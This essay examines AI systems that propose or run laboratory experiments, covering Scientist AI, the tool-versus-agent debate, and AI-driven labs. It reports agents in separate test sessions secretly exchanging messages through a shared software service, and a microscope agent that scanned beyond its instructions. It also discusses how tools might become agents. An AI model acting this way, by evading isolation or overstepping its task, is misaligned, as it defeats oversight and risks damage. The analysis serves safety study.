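Bengio and colleagues include a generator in the 2025 design because nobody can list all the experiments, so the design also puts no limit on what the generator may propose. The guardrail and the people in the laboratory would have to catch every unacceptable proposal. Bengio and colleagues mention that developers could narrow the search by using a general Scientist AI to train a smaller one that knows only about one field, since much research concerns a single field. A generator that knew about yeast but nothing about investors or laboratory managers would have trouble designing an experiment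 that involved them.

### When proposals shape the next dataset

Once people run the proposed experiments, the results become training data. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating each training run separately. Each run uses a fixed dataset, and later observations enter only subsequent runs, as ordinary records. A Predictor therefore gains nothing in the current run by influencing future measurements.

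Letting an AI choose the experiments doesn't in itself bias the conclusions. If each choice depends only on data already on record, Bayes' rule gives the right answer whichever experiment the AI picked. But the data can become lopsided. If a generator made the straight-line mistake about yeast and temperature, the next Predictor would also have little data on the middle of the range. A generator with a blind spot could violate Bengio and colleagues' assumption that a growing dataset eventually reveals everything observation could reveal about the world's causal structure.

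Developers may also let real-world consequences shape the system again through how they choose between versions. The natural way to judge an experiment generator is by how much people learned from its experiments. A team that keeps whichever version did best is selecting for results in the world, which the 2026 rule forbids for the Predictor. Doing this occasionally exerts only weak pressure, because choosing the better of two versions conveys at most one bit of information about their results, and choosing the best of a thousand conveys about ten. Reinforcement learning can convey far more because it adjusts the network after many results. Still, a company that retrained every week and always kept the best version would gradually be doing something similar.

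Critics also worry that a predictor could send itself messages through the world, by giving answers whose effects turn up in the next dataset. Lu and Bengio describe a case from 2026 in which AI agents passed messages to one another when they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI was testing the agents in separate sessions, but they discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

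Those agents had tools and tasks to complete, and the Predictor would have neither. LawZero replies that it would also keep no memory from one question to the next, and that training would never reward it for leaving a message. This removes the motive to leave one, at least within a run, but the Predictor could still pass messages on through its answers, because people will act on them and write about what happened.

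### What exists so far

Much of the Scientist AI has not been built yet. The 2025 account of the experiment generator describes a proposal and reports no results. Some of its components have worked in other settings. Researchers already use GFlowNets in scientific applications, and language models have chosen better questions and experiments when a program calculated the information gain for them. Those studies didn't use a Scientist AI or its safety rules.

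For the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues have proved the bound on dangerous Predictors, and that the ideal probabilities are consequence-invariant. They list testing contextualisation and estimating R for particular threats as future work. As a test that could prove them wrong, they suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't show that it is small, because dangerous networks might be hard to find.

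Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that it would take substantial empirical research to find out how well the design would combine with the way companies train AI now. Bengio, who is more optimistic, told 80,000 Hours that the approach can use the same raw data and many of the same tools as today's most advanced models, and that it won't take a decade. But the long-term plan is to train the system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people might have picked up some of their goals.

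## What changes if people carry out the experiments an AI proposes?

The idea that an AI should propose and people should act is older than LawZero. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a critique of the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. He complained that the organisation had neglected the difference between tools and agents. A *tool*, in his sense, uses the data it has to calculate which action would best serve some purpose, then displays that action with its likely consequences and some alternatives. An *agent* does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, but the user does the driving.

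Some people objected that a tool may need more data before it can score its options, and that collecting data is already something agents do. In a passage that also appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its present data as fixed and, if more data would help, displays what to collect and why. He would let it collect some data itself through a few simple actions that people had judged safe in advance. He also expected people to stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked.

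An experiment is a way of collecting data, so the same reply applies. The AI writes the protocol, and people decide whether to run it, carry it out, and find out what went wrong if it fails. The AI still searches for set-ups with particular consequences, as Yudkowsky said an experimenter must, but people do all the physical steering, including the debugging, whose steps are the hardest to list in advance.

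### Who did what in four projects

Several groups have worked roughly this way since 2025, though they left different amounts of the choosing to people.

| Project | Who or what chose the tests | Who ran them and handled faults |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist (Google, 2025) | Specialists, from the AI's ranked suggestions | Scientists at partner laboratories |
| Robin (FutureHouse, 2025) | Mostly Robin, which ranked its own suggestions | Biologists working with FutureHouse |
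| GPT-5 and DNA cloning (OpenAI, 2025) | GPT-5 | Scientists working with OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up |
| GPT-6.2 and protein design (OpenAI, 2026) | Specialised protein models, from GPT-6.2's designs | Onava, a protein company |

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that write, criticise and rank hypotheses in answer to a scientist's question. Specialists picked some of the drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several of these slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another trial, biologists at Imperial College London had already done the experiments when they asked the system how certain genetic parasites spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis, that the parasites take tails from different viruses, matched the group's unpublished result. The match is less striking because an earlier paper by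 the same group contained part of the answer.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, had its AI system Robin do more of the experimental cycle. Robin read the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, and suggested looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Biologists tested drugs from Robin's list of candidates on cultured cells. Robin analysed the results, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and suggested more drugs. The best in the cell tests was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma, but those tests can't show whether it would help patients with macular degeneration.

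OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project in which people made almost none of the choices. The task was to improve DNA cloning, in which biologists join a piece of DNA into a small ring and get bacteria to take up and copy the ring. For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions in each of five rounds. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and gave the best results back to the model. They offered no guidance apart from clarifying questions, and postponed a reaction only if the laboratory lacked the ingredients. The final procedure produced 79 times as many verified clones as the standard one from the same amount of DNA.

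People had to find the faults in that project. The first screens had measured each reaction only once, and when the scientists retested the top eight over a wider range of DNA dilutions, many of the gains shrank. OpenAI suspects that these reactions often left one of the two joints in the ring unsealed, so the outcome depended on whether the bacteria happened to repair it. A single lucky result could then advance a whole family of reactions to the next round. GPT-5 kept building on such results, and only the retest exposed them.

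In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 had designed the shapes of very small proteins meant to attach to five human proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that one specialised model then wrote the amino-acid sequences and two others chose which candidates were worth making. Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one. In *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 compared the result with the 19 percent that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had originally reported. The two figures are hard to compare because success rates depend heavily on the targets and on how strictly the candidates are filtered.

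Anthropic's Claude models had a higher rate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, between 22 and 35 percent of their designs attached, and they succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, though one, Adaptyv Bio, used an automated laboratory. A sixteenth target protein clumped together under the test conditions, and neither firm could get a usable measurement. Anthropic left the 120 designs for that target out of the analysis. That was reasonable in a test of the models' skill, but anyone who needed a drug for that target would have had to work out a different test.

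### Does the person in between make a difference?

In his 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems was less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." He argued that if a powerful AI with the wrong aims can start a chain of events through its outputs, it doesn't matter that the comments in its code describe the work as intellectual.

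A protocol on a screen affects the physical world when people carry it out. GPT-5 proposed adding a protein called RecA, and researchers soon added it to a tube. A weather forecast also has effects, such as leading people to carry umbrellas, but nobody calls it an agent for that reason. It matters more which effects the system selects its output to produce, and whether the person carrying out the protocol can foresee what it will do and refuse.

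A person carrying out one short protocol can usually tell what might go wrong. GPT-5's most effective change was to the second step of cloning, where bacteria take up the DNA. It proposed spinning the bacteria to the bottom of the tube, removing half the liquid and mixing them into what remained, all at 4 °C. Biologists generally avoid this because the cells are fragile. Anyone trained in the technique can see that the worst likely result is that the bacteria die.

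The answer is weaker when the product of the experiment is the hazard. A DNA sequence that codes for a toxin can do harm however carefully the technician follows the instructions. OpenAI kept to a harmless system and a narrow task partly for this reason. The answer also weakens over a long series of experiments. A hundred protocols can each look harmless but together produce something no reviewer would have approved, especially if different people review them.

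### Would a tool recommend turning itself into an agent?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool may undo the separation between proposing and acting without wanting to. Suppose people ask it for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. The best plan makes the most effective use of those resources, which include the AI itself, and the AI may be cleverer and faster than anybody else involved. So for almost any goal, the highest-scoring plan is to make the AI an agent that pursues the goal itself, and this plan scores higher the more capable the AI is.

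The plan could turn the tool into an agent without stating this openly. It could be a complicated scheme that does so as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan could still turn it into an agent.

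This argument is weak when applied to a single experiment. If a biologist asks which eight reactions to try tomorrow, the answer consists of ingredients, temperatures and times. The biologist would notice if the list included "Connect me to the robots", which isn't a reaction. That request also wouldn't score well, because a test's expected information gain doesn't depend on who runs it. In the example of the two tests for a gene, Test A has an expected information gain of 0.531 bits whether a person or a machine runs it.

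Armstrong's argument is much stronger for a broad goal. Suppose a foundation asks for the fastest way to find a treatment for macular degeneration. The AI could openly advise giving it direct control of an automated laboratory, and that might well be good advice. People also reach this conclusion on their own. In February 2026, two months after the cloning project, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* that it had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory.

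The version in which people simply follow the tool's advice also describes the cloning project fairly well. GPT-5 only displayed its proposals, so it counts as a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but the scientists ran whatever it displayed, apart from the delays over ingredients. OpenAI did this on purpose, to find out what the model could do without guidance. However, displaying a plan helps safety because people can reject it, and a laboratory that never rejects one has in effect added the step that turns a tool into an agent.

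### Can people judge a protocol they don't understand?

Karnofsky pictured the tool explaining its recommendation clearly, but Yudkowsky, in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, doubted that this would be easy. Suppose the AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People who ask why can't check for themselves that the protein will even fold as predicted. They might then require plans to be understandable, but this creates another problem, because the AI is now choosing its words for their effect on the listener. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the AI reports that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

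Experiments are also hard to judge for a more ordinary reason. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the optimal experiment is a "hard-hard problem" because a good answer is difficult both to find and to verify.

However, people don't have to know beforehand whether a proposed protein or reaction will work, because the experiment tests that. Nobody could have told from reading 322 protein designs which 35 would attach, so Onava made them to find out. Yudkowsky's cancer protein could likewise be tested on cells in a dish long before it was given to a patient, and if it folded wrongly, the loss would be a few weeks and some money.

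People can also test an AI's explanation rather than take it on trust. GPT-5 had proposed using RecA together with a second protein, gp32. According to OpenAI, gp32 untangles the loose ends of the DNA and RecA then helps them find their partners. If so, both proteins should be necessary. When the scientists tried each protein without the other, the reaction did worse than the standard one. With both, it did 2.6 times better. These results support the explanation.

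People do have to judge beforehand whether the test is safe to run. Some proposals are easy to reject without expertise. The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that, when asked to prevent human suffering, lists killing everyone alongside curing all diseases. Other proposals are harder to judge because only an expert, or nobody, would see the danger. A new protein that behaves unexpectedly poses little risk in a sealed plate but more in a patient or a river. There, the experiment can't serve as its own safety check, because any harm will have happened by the time the results are in.

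Reviewers may also rely too much on the AI's own description of its proposal. Armstrong has pointed out that a summary can leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present it as favorably as possible. Reading the protocol itself helps, and for a cloning reaction that takes a few minutes. But reading hundreds of amino-acid sequences tells people almost nothing, so they rely on other software. In the GPT-6.2 project, that software predicted how proteins fold and fit together, not whether they are harmful.

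### Do systems that choose their own data learn better?

Even if this division of labour is safe, it may not last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs, both because they are more useful and because they become more intelligent.

The argument about intelligence begins with what Gwern calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act and just give answers. Where actions help, it can do better. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful, and a long enough horizon to make exploring worthwhile. Gwern then argues that actions help nearly everywhere. Some data are more informative than others, so a system that picks its own examples learns faster. A medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would.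 An adaptive design that concentrates on whatever is proving hard to measure can be better by 50 percent or more than one that divides its effort equally.

All of this is true, but much of it isn't about acting on the physical world. Gwern's list of useful actions includes deciding which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. A system can do all of these inside a computer. Adaptive experiments have the same advantage whether a person or a machine carries them out. GPT-5 adapted its reactions over five rounds while people ran them.

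The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. He thinks it is hard to beat training a model to predict a fixed set of data as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. He describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" that took 99.9 percent of the computation, with a light adapter added to make it a useful chatbot. On this view, the agent can be a thin layer over a large predictor that has no agency. Barak still accepts that agents are useful and that companies will build them, and he doesn't argue that people must always stay involved.

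The protein projects fit Barak's picture in one respect, because OpenAI still relied on specialised predictors to fill in sequences and pick candidates, even though GPT-6.2 reasoned and wrote code. Faisal reports that OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 on average at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold2, a program built for this task, scored 0.93. But in a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7 percent of the internal model's designs passed, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's, so the specialised programs' lead may not last.

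Barak's figure of 99.9 percent is less accurate now, because developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning since GPT-3.5. This has made models much better at long problems in mathematics and programming, as Gwern would have expected. Most of this training takes place inside computers, where a program can check the answer, so the improvement is evidence that acting helps a system learn but much weaker evidence that the system has to act in a laboratory.

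The cloning project allows a rough comparison of adaptive and fixed choices. GPT-5 worked on the joining step over five rounds and 44 reactions, learning from results as it went, and improved it 2.6-fold. For the step in which bacteria take up the DNA, it proposed 13 changes in a single batch, and the best of them improved the step 36-fold. Most of the project's gain therefore came from ideas the model produced without any feedback from the laboratory. This doesn't show that adapting is useless, because the second step may have had more room for improvement.

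### How much do people slow things down?

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people take up a fraction h of the time in each cycle, speeding up everything else can make the cycle at most 1/h times as fast. In high-speed stock trading, where a human overseer might account for half the delay, a firm could at most double its speed this way, while a rival without an overseer would not have that limit.

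Biology experiments are slower than share trading, whether people or an AI direct them. A round of cloning takes one to two days. If a round takes 36 hours and a biologist spends one of those hours reading the next ten proposals, cutting out the review saves less than 3 percent of the time. Staff working hours can cause a longer delay. If staff can start a new round only in the morning, 36 hours becomes 48, and a robot that starts at any hour would save a quarter of the time. That is a reason to automate the lab work, but a reviewer could still approve the next batch in advance for each likely result.

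Human review takes up a larger share of the time when a laboratory runs many tests side by side. At ten minutes each, reviewing 322 protein designs would take about 54 hours. Doubling the number of designs would double the review time but add much less to the laboratory time, so people are most likely to stop reviewing designs in experiments like these.

People may also stop being good at choosing among an AI's experiments. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by picking among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, including mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. The same could happen to a scientist who picks among an AI's experiments, and at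 some point the laboratory would learn more by letting the AI choose.

A reviewer who only vetoes dangerous experiments is in a better position than the chess player, because the reviewer doesn't have to find the best option. A mistaken veto blocks only one experiment. But the reviewer still needs to know enough to recognise a danger, and that knowledge may fade in someone who has approved many safe protocols in a row.

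Competition pushes against even this modest role. Karnofsky thought that general AI would by default be a tool, since most software seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the software that consults them and overlook the rest, such as the software that reallocates a computer's memory or adjusts a car's fuel mix. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a LessWrong user later asked how anyone could tell who had been right. For work done on computers, the evidence by 2026 fairly clearly favors Yudkowsky, since companies run thousands of agents built on general models. Laboratories have moved more slowly, but when OpenAI announced its automated laboratory, it gave nearly the same reason as Gwern, that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration".

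## What have AI-run laboratories shown?

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. An early example was the robot scientist Adam, whose software used a hand-written model of yeast. Later laboratories used programs that had learned from published recipes, and since 2025 several have used general language models to choose experiments.

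### Powders at Berkeley

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds by heating mixtures of powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave it 57 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so. For each target, programs trained on about 33,000 published procedures suggested up to five sets of starting powders and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the software compared each pattern with those of known and predicted compounds.

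If the target made up less than half of the product, another program looked for a better recipe. It was based on the assumption that solids react two at a time, and it recorded which pairs had reacted and what they had formed. It then searched for a route that left plenty of energy to drive the final step. For one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, an early route passed through two very stable phosphates, which left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom for that step. A route through a different phosphate left 77, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

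In 17 days the A-Lab ran 353 experiments and made 36 of the 57 compounds, according to a later corrected count. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of them. The lab made the other six only after the second program replaced recipes that had yielded nothing.

The software could choose starting powders from a stock of substances that are stable in air, and change the temperature, but it couldn't regrind a sample halfway through or leave it in the furnace for longer. Chemists do both when a reaction is slow, and slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 clear failures. Szymanski and colleagues reground the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two of the missing compounds. People also refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with hardware faults, which occurred at an average rate of 3.9 percent across the stations over a year and a half.

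### What had the A-Lab made?

The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 41, along with the two that people had finished by hand, and concluded that none was new.

Disorder caused much of the trouble. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two metals often share the same positions at random, and researchers may not be able to tell the two arrangements apart from the X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues thought that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They also argued that before announcing a new compound that fits the pattern, researchers should check whether known ones fit as well. The A-Lab had a version of the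 missing-theory problem, because the database that supplied its targets contains no disordered compounds. A target could look new because its known relatives were missing from the database.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's two leaders, posted further data in support of the results. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could analyse the samples better, but he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In their *Author Correction*, which the journal Nature published in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand and found that the software had been right about 36 of 40 compounds. X-rays alone couldn't show whether it had been right about the other four. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

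The synthesis results remain fairly credible, but the claim of discovery does not. The corrected count still includes disordered versions of the targets as successes. That is reasonable in a test of whether a machine can find a working recipe, but it doesn't address the objection that chemists had already made many of these materials.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (May 2026) wrote in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that discovery in the natural sciences depends on physical verification that is "slow, partial, and itself requires interpretation". They point out that a synthesis can take months and that somebody must interpret the result before it counts as evidence. The A-Lab fits part of this description. It wasn't especially slow, averaging about 21 experiments a day, but the X-rays gave only part of the answer, and the dispute over what they showed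 lasted two years.

### 480 plates of protein

Biologists can make a protein without living cells by breaking bacteria open and adding DNA, nutrients and a source of energy to the extract. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make this process cheaper, in an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Each reaction took place in a small well and had a volume of 20 microlitres. Machines put the same 9 microlitres of buffer, DNA and cell extract into every well, and GPT-5 chose the other 11 from a list of salts, sugars, amino acids and other reagents. Each plate held 78 of GPT-5's mixtures, with four copies of each. A program checked every design before the robots ran it.

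The laboratory ran 480 of these plates in six rounds over six months, with about 29,500 different mixtures. (Smith and colleagues give totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures for the whole project.) The cheapest mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre, up from 2.39. Another of the top mixtures worked less well for other proteins, producing detectable amounts of nine of the twelve tested.

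OpenAI reports a 40 percent cut in cost. The figure is right, but GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the cut. The paper's numbers imply that a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the old one. About $330 of that difference comes from using less DNA and cell extract, and the laboratory's procedure, not GPT-5, fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5's main achievement was getting more protein from a reaction that contained less of the expensive ingredients.

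Even in this work, GPT-5 had help before the fourth round. Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the extract, and the researchers gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. However, GPT-5 had suggested several of the cheap ingredients behind that record before it saw the paper.

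The first serious problem was that identical mixtures gave different results. GPT-5 pointed out in its notebook entries on each batch of data that the spread between copies was sometimes above 40 percent. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand to find out why. Some solutions were too concentrated for the dispenser to measure accurately, so the staff diluted them. Others tended to form solid particles, so the staff replaced one ingredient and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline. The typical spread fell to 17 percent.

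Only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors. On one, GPT-5 tried to reduce the required amount of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells ended up too full. On the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units. The only reagents it added were two sugars, and the wells made no protein. Staff changed the automatic check to catch the buffer error.

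GPT-5 also kept proposing reagents that weren't on its list. The researchers asked it to rank its suggestions, then bought those they could find for sale and added them to the list. Several ended up in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes it proposed weren't for sale, so it had to work without them. Like the planner that needed a stronger magnet, GPT-5 was limited by what was available, but it could request what was missing and leave people to decide whether to get it.

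### An agent that carried on

An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a fine tip on a tiny flexible arm called a cantilever. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) let language models operate one by writing short programs. The researchers gave the models 100 tasks and ran each three times. Some were as simple as withdrawing the tip from the surface, while a harder one involved taking an image with given settings and finding the highest point in it.

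GPT-4o scored 65 percent, with half marks for partly correct answers, and GPT-3.5 scored 33 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done best in earlier tests of knowledge about materials, made errors in 52 percent of its trials, most often by assigning a task to the wrong part of the system. GPT-4o made errors in 29 percent. Most of its errors were faulty code, but in 5.7 percent of trials (about 17 of 300) it departed from its instructions.

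The earlier version of the study, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, includes a log of an agent going beyond its instructions. A user asked it to change the cantilever type in the microscope's software. The agent did so, then brought the tip down to the surface and started a scan. At the end, it listed all three actions. In another case, the user asked for an image and a friction measurement, and the agent again did more than that. Mandal and colleagues call this *sleepwalking* and suggest that the models may act from memory instead of following the request.

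The log fits that explanation. The agent's standing instructions included a routine for capturing an image: set the parameters, approach the surface if the user asks, then scan. When asked to change one setting, the agent seems to have run the whole routine. The log shows no sign that it was seeking more data or more control of the instrument, so this isn't much like the open-ended steering that worries Yudkowsky. Running the routine was still risky, because a badly timed approach can damage the tip.

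Mandal and colleagues had restricted what the agent could do. They withheld the documentation for delicate jobs such as aligning the laser. When they asked the agent to install extra software, it failed, as they had intended. These limits didn't prevent the unwanted scan, because the agent was allowed both to approach the surface and to scan.

The error rates are out of date because all four models in the study are from 2024. GPT-5 had a far lower error rate, with two bad plates out of 480, but its task was easier. It only had to specify mixtures, while the microscope agents had to write the code that moved the instrument.

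### Noticing that something is wrong

The microscope agent could also debug its own code, with up to 20 attempts at each problem. This is easier than most laboratory debugging, because a program that crashes usually produces an error message. By contrast, the loose cable at the OPERA neutrino experiment produced a believable but wrong number.

Tuning an instrument is closer to physical debugging. When a microscope is well tuned, its left-to-right scan of a standard test sample should match its right-to-left scan. The microscope agent improved this match by adjusting three feedback settings, which took 45 images and a little under 19 minutes, but researchers had written the search procedure and the agent only started it. The language-model agents of Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did more. They planned, ran and analysed experiments on quantum-computing hardware, and matched expert scientists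 at calibrating it. In both cases, people could say beforehand what a well-adjusted instrument should do, so the experimenters' regress didn't arise.

*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google prototype agent that designs molecules, plans tests on a liquid-handling robot, reads the results and revises its designs. In a screening experiment with myoglobin, a muscle protein, the agent found what seemed to be a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The agent then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Adding the control was the most important step, and 张 leaves open whether the agent or a researcher suggested it.

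Bisht and colleagues are pessimistic about this sort of reasoning, citing an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs and revised a belief because it had been refuted in only 26 percent. An agent that treats contradictory results as noise will be bad at finding faults, even if it operates the equipment well.

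The position paper attributes this partly to the text models are trained on. Experienced researchers can recognise a curve with the wrong shape without being able to explain how, and they seldom publish their failures. Bisht and colleagues also found that models tend to suggest similar ideas. They asked 12 models for hypotheses that would extend published papers. For papers on materials, ten suggestions from ten different models contained the equivalent of 3.6 distinct ideas, compared with 2.9 when all ten came from one model. A laboratory that can't explain a fault may therefore gain little by asking a second model.

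They conclude that larger models and better surrounding software won't be enough to produce an autonomous scientist. Their evidence supports the point about software better than the point about models. In the analysis of 25,000 runs, the choice of model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for 1.5 percent, which suggests that a better model could help a great deal.

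The shortage of recorded failures may also be temporary. Bisht and colleagues mention a program trained on unpublished failed syntheses that predicted good conditions for new syntheses better than experienced chemists did. Self-driving laboratories produce many such records. About 70 percent of the A-Lab's 353 recipes failed to make their target, and its software logged each failure.

Their claim that current agents can't use physical results to correct the models behind their predictions is also a little too strong. The A-Lab's software identified 88 different reactions between pairs of substances in its own experiments and used this record to choose later recipes. But it didn't correct the calculations that had predicted the targets. When the experiments cast doubt on three of those predictions, people worked out why.

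### A laboratory that adds to its own procedures

All of these laboratories relied on equipment and procedures that people had set up. *Self-Building Labs* (Aspuru-Guzik, October 2026) points out that self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures people built them for, and that adapting one to a new experiment takes a lot of engineering. The paper describes a system that does much of this engineering itself. Given a scientific goal, the system works out which abilities the laboratory lacks and develops them. It can plan the room's layout, build a computer model of the equipment, program the robots' movements, and write the experimental procedure.

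Bai, Zhao and colleagues tested their system by making quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light shines on them. On the project's website, they describe an experiment with 96 wells and 19 robotic stages that compared reagents and acidity levels. The system developed the steps for handling liquids, sealing the plate, moving it between robots and measuring the light. It tried operations in simulation before running them on real equipment. At one point, a robot had to fit one part into another more precisely than its camera and calibration allowed, so it guided the part in using the forces on its arm.

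When the camera proved too inaccurate, the software found the right position by touch, which is a kind of debugging. The system also expanded the set of tasks its laboratory could perform, which neither the A-Lab nor GPT-5 could do. But researchers set the goals, approved the plans and resolved uncertainties, and other software limited what the robots could do during a run. The group still plans to test whether saving and reusing these skills reduces the need for human help. The demonstration was a single experiment on a well-known kind of material, so it shows more about building a laboratory than about making discoveries in one.

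### Limit or choice?

| Laboratory | What the software could change | Experiments | Who dealt with unexpected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Starting powders and temperature | 353 | People |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Reagents in 11 of every 20 microlitres | About 29,500 mixtures | Staff, after GPT-5 had noticed some of the symptoms |
| Microscope agent | Settings, tip position, scans and its own code | 300 trials per model | The agent for code; people for delicate adjustments |
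| Google's prototype | Molecule designs and test plans | Not given | The agent revised its designs; people supervised the robot |
| Self-building laboratory | Layout, robot movements and procedures | One, with 96 wells | The system for robot movements; people for remaining uncertainties |

The clearest successes, the 36 powders and the cheaper protein, used bounded steering. People fixed what the software could vary, and it found good combinations they hadn't tried. This is good evidence that a fixed set of options can be very useful when the goal is a better recipe. It is weaker evidence about the rest of science, because the researchers picked problems that suited their equipment. Neither project needed a new kind of measurement, whereas the biologists studying *MET15* did.

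People made most of the unplanned repairs. Sisson (2026) titled an article about round-the-clock laboratories *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. The reasons people did this work vary by laboratory, and only some concern what AI can do.

At Ginkgo, Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write the laboratory's protocols, so that it would explore the biology instead of "writing, attempting to run, and debugging" them. They never tested whether it could have done that work. The A-Lab's software couldn't regrind a sample because nobody had given it that option, and Szymanski and colleagues recommend adding it. The microscope group reserved delicate adjustments for trained people because a small coding error could ruin the instrument. GPT-4o produced faulty code in more than a fifth of trials, which suggests the precaution was wise.

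The self-building laboratory shows that some of these restrictions no longer reflect a technical limit. By late 2026 an AI system could write new robot procedures and improve them after a physical trial. There is much less evidence that AI systems can do the other half of debugging, which is working out why a result is wrong when nothing has visibly broken. GPT-5 noticed the uneven results at Ginkgo, but people identified the bad solutions, using tests that GPT-5 could not run.

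A laboratory could test whether an agent needs the freedom to propose its own checks by creating faults on purpose. The OPERA physicists did something similar when they screwed their cable in wrongly to see the effect. Researchers could loosen a connection or dilute a stock solution without telling the agent, then see whether it finds the cause and what it asks to change. They could run the test with the agent limited to a fixed list of checks, and again with the agent free to propose others. If it found as many faults using only the list, that would be a good reason to keep the list.

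## Can an AI be limited to a fixed catalog of approved protocols?

A *protocol catalog* is a fixed list of written procedures and permitted equipment settings that people approve in advance. The AI may choose only from this list, but it doesn't have to ask each time. This is a form of bounded steering, and it appeals to people who want an AI to run experiments but don't want to rely on its good intentions.

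### How a catalog works

A yeast laboratory could set one up like this:

1. Experts write each protocol and approve a range for every setting. The entry for a growth test might allow 50 strains, temperatures from 25 to 35 °C, and up to two grams of a nutrient per litre.
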